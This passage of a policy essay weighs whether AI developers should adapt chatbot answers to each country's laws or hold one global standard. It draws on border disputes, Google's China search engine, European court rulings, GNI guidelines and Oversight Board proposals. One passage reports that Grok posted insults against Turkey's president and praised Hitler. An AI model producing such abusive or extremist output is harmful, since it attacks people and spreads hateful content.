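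In a border dispute, deciding who counts as the public means taking a side. Anyone surveying "the Indian public" has to decide whether to include people in the part of Kashmir that Pakistan administers, Hindus who fled the Kashmir valley around 1990, and people who have moved there since. Counting Taiwan's 23 million people as part of the Chinese public concedes Beijing's claim, and leaving them out rejects it.

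Some disputes are about who belongs to the country. Myanmar's government denies that the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, are one of the country's native peoples. Its 2014 census left out about a million people in Rakhine State, most of them Rohingya, because officials would not record that name. A researcher who used the census to build a representative sample would unintentionally exclude them too.

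An accurate sample can also include too few members of a minority for their views to affect the result. Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir has about 1% of India's population, so a survey of 1,000 Indians would include about ten people from there. Huang and colleagues' method would protect them only if the software grouped them separately, which is very unlikely with so few people.

Researchers could instead survey each party separately, which for Kashmir might mean Indians, Pakistanis, Chinese and Kashmiris, and require support from all of them. But multiplying the shares sets a much stricter test as groups are added. A rule that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81 with two groups and 0.66 with four, which is below the American experiment's cut-off. The researchers would have to lower the cut-off or accept only the blandest rules, a problem that Steingrüber and Baum call the "lowest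 common normative denominator". They would also have to decide which groups to count. Counting Kashmiris on each side of the Line of Control separately would make five groups and reduce the same rule's score to 0.59.

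## Should developers adapt values to each country or hold one standard?

Even if researchers found a rule about Kashmir that Indians, Pakistanis, Chinese and Kashmiris could all accept, a developer would still have to decide whether to apply it everywhere as a global standard or localize its models to each country's own rule. Search engines, map makers and social networks have faced this choice for about twenty years, so there is some evidence of how each policy works out.

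### The case for localization

People are entitled to govern themselves, and that includes deciding which speech to forbid. If Germany's parliament outlaws Holocaust denial, a company in California has no right to overrule that decision because American law is more permissive.

This is a good reason to obey German law in Germany, but a much weaker reason to adopt a government's account of the past, since winning an election doesn't make anyone better informed about what happened. The argument also covers only rules a country made through its own lawful procedures. It wouldn't cover India's March 2024 advisory, because the ministry cited no law that let it demand approval for AI models.

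Localization can also keep a service available. Prabu and Ross (2024), in *GNI ALF 2024 on Global Dynamics in Govt Demands of Tech*, report that Alex Walden of Google defended the company's compliance with some government demands as a way to keep operating. Google regards offering its services as a critical part of its commitment to free expression.

That argument is convenient for a company that earns money by staying, but it can still be right, depending on what users lose and what else they could use. An Indian user who gets the official map from a chatbot that answers most other questions freely loses little. People in China can already choose among chatbots that follow the national standard, so a foreign one that passed the same tests would add much less.

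Cultural knowledge is mostly a reason to train every version of a model better. A model will serve Indians badly if it doesn't know that some of them call 6 December Black Day and others call it Shaurya Diwas, but someone in Ohio who asks about the date needs to know both names too. Cultural knowledge does also justify some differences in how a model interprets a question. An Estonian who asks about "the occupation" may well mean the Soviet one, while a Norwegian almost certainly means the German one.

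The last argument is that a global standard really consists of the values of the developer's home country. Authoritarian governments now say their societies shouldn't have to accept Western values embedded in AI, according to the Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia*. Their motives are suspect, but the charge has some force. Anthropic's published test of even-handedness concerns American politics, and American views on free speech and religion are far from universal.

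The charge is much weaker on questions of fact, since the statement "China controls Aksai Chin" does not depend on American values. Where a global standard is parochial, giving each government its own version only means that users get their government's values instead. Involving more countries in writing the standard would be a better remedy, though a slow one.

### The case for one standard

Adapting a model's values to each country tends to favour the government's views, which may differ from those of its people. Only the government can fine the developer or block its product, so the developer has a strong incentive to treat the official view as the local one. Supporters of adaptation can fairly reply that a foreign company doesn't represent the people either. The government's influence is therefore a reason not to present official accounts as neutral, but it doesn't show that the developer's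 own account is any better.

When a developer withholds a subject only in the country that bans it, minorities usually lose most, because the subject often concerns them more than anyone else. A Uyghur in Berlin could still get an answer about the detention camps in Xinjiang, but a Uyghur in Ürümqi could not. Defenders of adaptation reply that a developer that insists on one standard may lose access to the country, leaving the minority with only the chatbots the state approves. That argument holds only if the adapted version would be more candid than the approved chatbots.

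One standard also avoids giving users in different countries different accounts of the same event. Google Maps shows some borders differently depending on the user's country. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, users in Russia saw a solid international border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine. Users in Ukraine saw no such border, and most other people saw a dashed line. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Kashmir appeared fully Indian to users in India and disputed to users elsewhere. Google said it follows local law in countries where it has a local version of the map and marks disputes with dashed lines elsewhere.

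When a product varies by country, hiding the differences from users is a bigger problem than the differences themselves. Textbooks and newspapers in neighbouring countries have long given conflicting accounts, but readers know that an Indian newspaper is Indian. Google offers its map as one product under one name, and a user in Delhi can't tell from it that someone in London sees a different border.

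Finally, a developer that changes an answer for one government shows all the others that it can, which will probably lead them to ask for changes too. Slippery-slope predictions like this are often wrong, so this one needs checking against what has happened to other companies.

### Google's search engine in China

In January 2006 Google launched Google.cn, a search engine for mainland China that filtered its results. Some sensitive keywords returned nothing. Others returned a shortened list with a notice that local law kept some results from appearing, as the Internet Governance Project described. This was an early version of the compromise OpenAI now promises for ChatGPT, which is to leave some content out but tell the user.

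Google's censored Chinese site lasted four years. In January 2010, after attacks on its systems that originated in China, Google announced that it would stop censoring the site. *Google.cn Redirects to Hong Kong...For Now* (York, 2010) described two options for the company, which were to send users to a site outside the mainland or to stop offering a Chinese service. On 22 March, Google began redirecting users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It said the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement (Google, 2010).

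Chinese officials did not accept the redirect either. PBS's *Google Stops Redirect for Chinese Users* (2010) reported that by the end of June, Google had agreed to stop automatically sending mainland users to Hong Kong, in the hope of keeping its licence. Users could still follow a link to the Hong Kong site. In 2014 the authorities blocked most of Google's services.

Supporters of either policy can cite this story. Google's notice was honest, but the company still decided it could not go on filtering. Its withdrawal didn't make Chinese search freer, and mainland users lost a search engine that many liked. The cyberattack makes the lesson less clear, because Google might have kept filtering for years without it.

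A chatbot couldn't repeat the 2006 arrangement in China anyway. A search engine could satisfy the censors by leaving out results, but the national standard limits how often a chatbot can refuse to answer.

### Two European rulings on worldwide removal

European courts have had to decide how far a country's rules on content should reach. The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to apply these removals to every version of its search engine worldwide.

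The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 24 September 2019* (2019) held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all the member states, and take measures that prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people searching there from reaching them. The judges noted that many countries don't recognise a right to have such links removed, and that the balance between privacy and access to information probably varies a good deal around the world and could vary even within the EU.

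That reasoning strengthens the case for localization, at least where a law balances two values. It also shows the merit of geoblocking, or withholding content only from users in a given country. Google had already been doing this since March 2016 for users in the requester's country, according to Chambers and Partners' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*. Geoblocking gives users in that country less information, but it keeps the country's rule from limiting what people elsewhere can see.

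The judges said that EU law does not require worldwide removal but does not forbid it either, so a French court or regulator could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

Nine days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled on a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician who had sued Facebook over a user's comment that Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) held that a national court may order a host such as Facebook to remove identical comments, and some equivalent ones, whoever posted them. The order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law, though the judges gave little guidance on those limits.

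Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the court in the Google case, had warned that less democratic regimes might copy a rule of worldwide removal. A court in India, a democracy, adopted such a rule first. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Domestic Cases Asserting Global Internet Jurisdiction* (2020) reports that the Delhi High Court cited both European rulings with approval in *Ramdev vs. Facebook*. The court held that platforms must remove unlawful content worldwide if it was posted from India, or risk losing their safe harbour.

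This is fairly good evidence that concessions spread, though here the concession came from judges rather than a company. If every country followed the Delhi court, people everywhere could read only what the strictest country allowed. Even someone who wants one standard for facts should therefore prefer a geoblock to a worldwide order.

### Turkey restricts Grok

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked about 50 posts that Grok had written on X, but Grok stayed available in Turkey. The authorities said the posts insulted President Erdoğan, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk (the republic's founder) and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls the order the first official censorship of Grok by any country.

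X deleted some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. A post hidden in Turkey can still be read in Germany, while deleting it gives the Turkish decision worldwide effect. But X may have had its own reasons for the deletions, because Grok had also been praising Hitler that week and xAI said it was removing "inappropriate posts" in general.

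The Turkish government's complaint about Grok's profanity was reasonable, but Turkish authorities also restrict speech that isn't abusive. Global Voices reports that they had blocked the website of Kaos GL, the country's leading LGBTQ+ platform, the month before, and that a court fined the investigative journalist Furkan Karabay that July for posts it considered insulting to the president. A developer that trained its model to satisfy Turkish courts would probably have to make it avoid a lot of ordinary criticism.

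A later order covered Grok's entire X account. Both orders cited national security, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, though the complaint about the 50 posts was that they were insulting. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish scholar of internet law, said Turkey was also the first country to block the account, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. But X had not enforced the order when Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* appeared. Enforcing it would have kept people in Turkey from calling on Grok in public threads, but not from using the separate chat window inside X.

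The reports disagree about what X conceded. A heading in Bianet's article says that an earlier ban order was not implemented, while the Stockholm Center for Freedom says that X had acted on the 50 posts. The second order may have come because X gave in to the first, as the sequence suggests, or because X ignored it. We therefore can't tell from this case which policy makes a government ask for more.

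### How an answer differs from a post or a link

The Turkish court could list the posts it wanted to block because they already existed, but people in Turkey could still ask the chatbot for similar insults. A chatbot writes each answer on request, and the wording changes each time, so a useful order has to describe the kind of answer to block.

In the Glawischnig-Piesczek case, the European court allowed orders against "equivalent" comments only if the message stays essentially the same and the host can find them without making its own assessment of the content, for example with automated tools. This test works for a sentence that other users copy with small changes, but not for most of what a model writes. If a court banned the claim that a president is a thief, a chatbot could still write a fable about a greedy sultan, and someone would have to judge whether the fable makes the same claim.

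Links and posts have outside authors, and a page that Google hides is still there for anyone who knows the address. But a chatbot's description of a border comes from the developer's own system, and many users will assume that the developer stands behind it. At the 2024 forum, Alex Warofka of Meta said he expected governments to demand that models stop criticising them. He said that resisting would take new thinking because everyone knows that users write what appears on social media, unlike a model's output (as summarised by Prabu and Ross).

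The missing part is also harder to notice in a chatbot's answer, because the paragraph reads smoothly without it. When a search engine removes one link, the other links still appear, and a careful user may spot the gap by comparing the results with another search engine's.

A developer can confine a restriction to Turkey by using a system prompt or output filter that switches on only for users there. If it changes the model through post-training, the restriction reaches everyone who uses that model, unless it trains a separate copy for Turkey. It can't geoblock a model that people have downloaded, because the developer doesn't know where they run it.

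### Fixed facts, local tone and marked omissions

A developer could combine the two policies by keeping the facts the same everywhere and adapting the language and tone to each country. If a country's law forbids some content, the developer would leave it out only for users in that country and show them a notice. OpenAI's policy for ordinary ChatGPT comes close to this.

Adapting to each country works fairly well when a law forbids saying something. If a user in Istanbul asks for a satirical poem about Erdoğan, the chatbot could decline and explain that Turkish law punishes insults to the president. A user in Berlin would get the poem. The user in Istanbul goes without it but isn't told anything false, and knows to look elsewhere. The same method would let a developer obey Germany's ban on Holocaust denial without applying it in the United States.

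The middle course depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the notice itself is lawful. A government that bans both a subject and any mention of the ban leaves the developer with an unexplained gap, which is much closer to deception.

Second, a chatbot that leaves something out for legal reasons has to leave out enough that the rest of the answer doesn't mislead the user. Some critics feared that Poland's 2018 law would stop people from discussing the Polish perpetrators at Jedwabne. If a chatbot omitted them but still wrote that the massacre took place under German occupation, its answer would be accurate, but most readers would blame the Germans alone. The chatbot should instead decline to say who carried out the killings and give the legal reason.

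Geoblocks don't stop everyone, since people travel and use software that disguises their location. These gaps are less serious because the European court accepted measures that only discourage users from getting around a block. A government that demands a perfect block is in effect demanding worldwide removal.

### When the law demands an affirmation

A law can also require someone to make a particular claim. Maps of India published in India must show Aksai Chin as part of India, while maps published in China must show it as part of China. A developer that publishes maps in both countries therefore can't present the same facts in each. The two borders can't both be correct, even if a notice explains to users why they differ.

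Publishers have long tried to avoid this problem with disclaimers. The law journal that reprinted the ruling in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* carries a note that its publisher "remains neutral with regard to jurisdictional claims in published maps". Such a note protects the publisher more than it informs readers, who still don't know which borders are disputed. It also doesn't protect the publisher from a law that requires maps to show a particular border.

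Indian law applies only if the developer draws a map, so a chatbot in Delhi can decline to draw one and explain in words who controls what, without changing its facts. In China, a refusal to discuss geography counts against the model, so the developer has to say something about the border, and testers will judge whether it is acceptable. The middle course fails completely only when a state both requires an answer and decides its content.

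Many laws fall between requiring silence and requiring affirmation. A ban on Holocaust denial still allows a chatbot to say nothing about the Holocaust. A rule that a national chatbot must follow the school curriculum could require it to affirm the curriculum's account of an event that the rule never mentions.

### The options that remain

BIICL, a British legal research institute, says that companies facing a law that conflicts with human rights can find another way to comply, challenge the law in court, delay, practise "responsible non-compliance", or leave the country. A developer whose chatbot has to affirm a border has five main options, and their results differ greatly between India and China.

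| Option | User in Delhi asks for a map of India | User in China asks about the border with India |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Lawful, but the map shows India's claim as settled | Lawful, but the answer states China's claim as fact |
| Decline the topic | Lawful, and the chatbot can still describe the dispute in words | Counts towards the 5% limit on refusals |
| Attribute the claim to the state | Probably lawful, as an official map with a caption explaining that the law requires it and that Pakistan and China disagree | Uncertain, since a tester may object to any mention of India's claim |
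| Contest the order | Possible, though an Indian user may have to bring the free speech claim | Very unlikely to succeed |
| Leave | Users lose a chatbot that answers most questions freely | Users lose little if the chatbot had to pass the same tests as its Chinese rivals |

Attribution is usually the best of these options. "India's official map shows Aksai Chin inside India" is true in every country, so the developer can obey a law about the map without changing the facts it states. But a caption is lost when someone saves and shares the image, so the developer should put the attribution inside the image, if Indian officials allow it.

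Declining to provide a map is a reasonable second choice, because a written answer can replace most of it, but declining to discuss a whole subject, such as the history of Kashmir, is a poor one. A developer that declines whenever a government complains also rewards governments for complaining.

Contesting an order makes most sense where judges are independent and the order is vague. Kunal Kamra and the press groups defeated India's fact-check rule, but it took them more than a year. While a case is pending, a company has to obey or accept the risk of refusing. Its local employees may bear most of that risk, as the head of Twitter's Indian business found, so a developer with no staff in the country can take a firmer position.

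A developer should leave a country only as a last resort, and Google's experience shows that leaving may not help the users left behind. Leaving becomes the right choice when the developer can stay only by presenting a falsehood as its own view and hiding that a law required it. Users would then be better off with a local chatbot they already know the state controls.

### UN Guiding Principle 23

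Companies can draw on existing guidance. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed principles on business and human rights drafted by John Ruggie, the Secretary-General's special representative (*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, 2011). One of them, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, covers conflicts with local law.

Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. If the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour" the principles behind those rights. According to the official commentary, they should respect those principles as far as possible and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

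For a chatbot in India, this suggests showing the official map with an honest caption, which complies with the law and gives users as much information as it allows. The demand for proof is also useful, because a developer that claims to have done its best should be able to show the order it received and the change it made.

But Principle 23 is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. It gives no rule for when a company should disobey or leave, and companies can use the phrase "the greatest extent possible" to excuse a great deal. It also does not settle what a neutral answer contains, because human rights protect access to information but do not determine where a border lies. The United Nations' official edition, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), opens with a disclaimer about frontiers and boundaries.

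### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, has turned these principles into more practical instructions for its member companies, including Google and Meta. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, a company that receives a government demand should insist that officials follow their own country's legal procedure. The company should ask for the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. It should interpret the government's jurisdiction narrowly and tell users what it has blocked, why and on whose authority.

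India's advisory of March 2024 shows how this could help. A member could have written back to ask which law let the ministry demand permission for a new model. That would have exposed the legal problem lawyers had already noticed, without openly defying the ministry.

Members should also refuse voluntary agreements that would require them to limit users' free expression in ways that conflict with the initiative's principles. This would arguably stop a member from accepting a customer's request for a public chatbot that follows a monarchy's political line. It would matter much less for a tool that only drafts a ministry's letters.

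The Global Network Initiative's instructions give companies wide discretion. Companies should challenge excessive demands in "appropriate cases", and an explanatory note accepts that challenging every demand is neither practical nor desirable. According to *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the initiative does not tell members whether to enter or leave a country. Independent assessors review each member every two years, but their reports are confidential, and the public gets only a general summary. The initiative's board then decides whether the member is making a good-faith effort and improving over time. This standard is forgiving, but a stricter one might drive companies away.

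The Global Network Initiative wrote these instructions mostly for blocked content and demands for personal data, and its staff have started to adapt them to AI. Its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) covers investment, procurement and informal influence as well as laws. This is sensible because a government that buys a customized model may have more say over its answers than one that passes a law. The initiative also warns that if governments set conditions on what goes into a model to restrict what comes out, the effects are likely to be disproportionate and unintended. It held a further session on the subject for members, and Abdalla wrote it up in November in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

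### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study of refusals ends with the most specific proposals for AI companies. The Board wants companies to publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights, and to disclose how they respond to those demands at every stage, including training and the review before release. This goes well beyond the usual transparency report, which counts removed posts and would miss a change to training text that a government persuaded a developer to make.

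Companies should give users a clear notice when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure, formal or informal, has affected an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. Companies should also look for restrictions that their models have learned by accident, and pass on what they know to the businesses and governments that build on those models.

Meta has shown that part of this is practical for social media. In 2024 it began telling users when it removed their posts because of a government request, as the Oversight Board had recommended. The Board also points to geoblocking as a less restrictive way for platforms to obey a bad law.

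Notifying users will be harder for chatbots. Meta knows when it has removed a post, but a developer may not know that its model has learned to avoid discussing the king of Cambodia. A notice is feasible when a filter blocks an answer in one country, but much less so when the model learned to avoid the topic from its training text. The Board's proposals are also only advice, unlike its decisions about posts, and five of the six companies it studied have no obligation to respond.

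The Global Network Initiative's instructions and the Board's proposals mainly concern governments that want something removed. They don't help much when a ministry wants something added, such as when it wants a chatbot to draw a certain border. Either body could fill the gap by also requiring that, if a law prescribes an answer, the company attribute the answer to that law.
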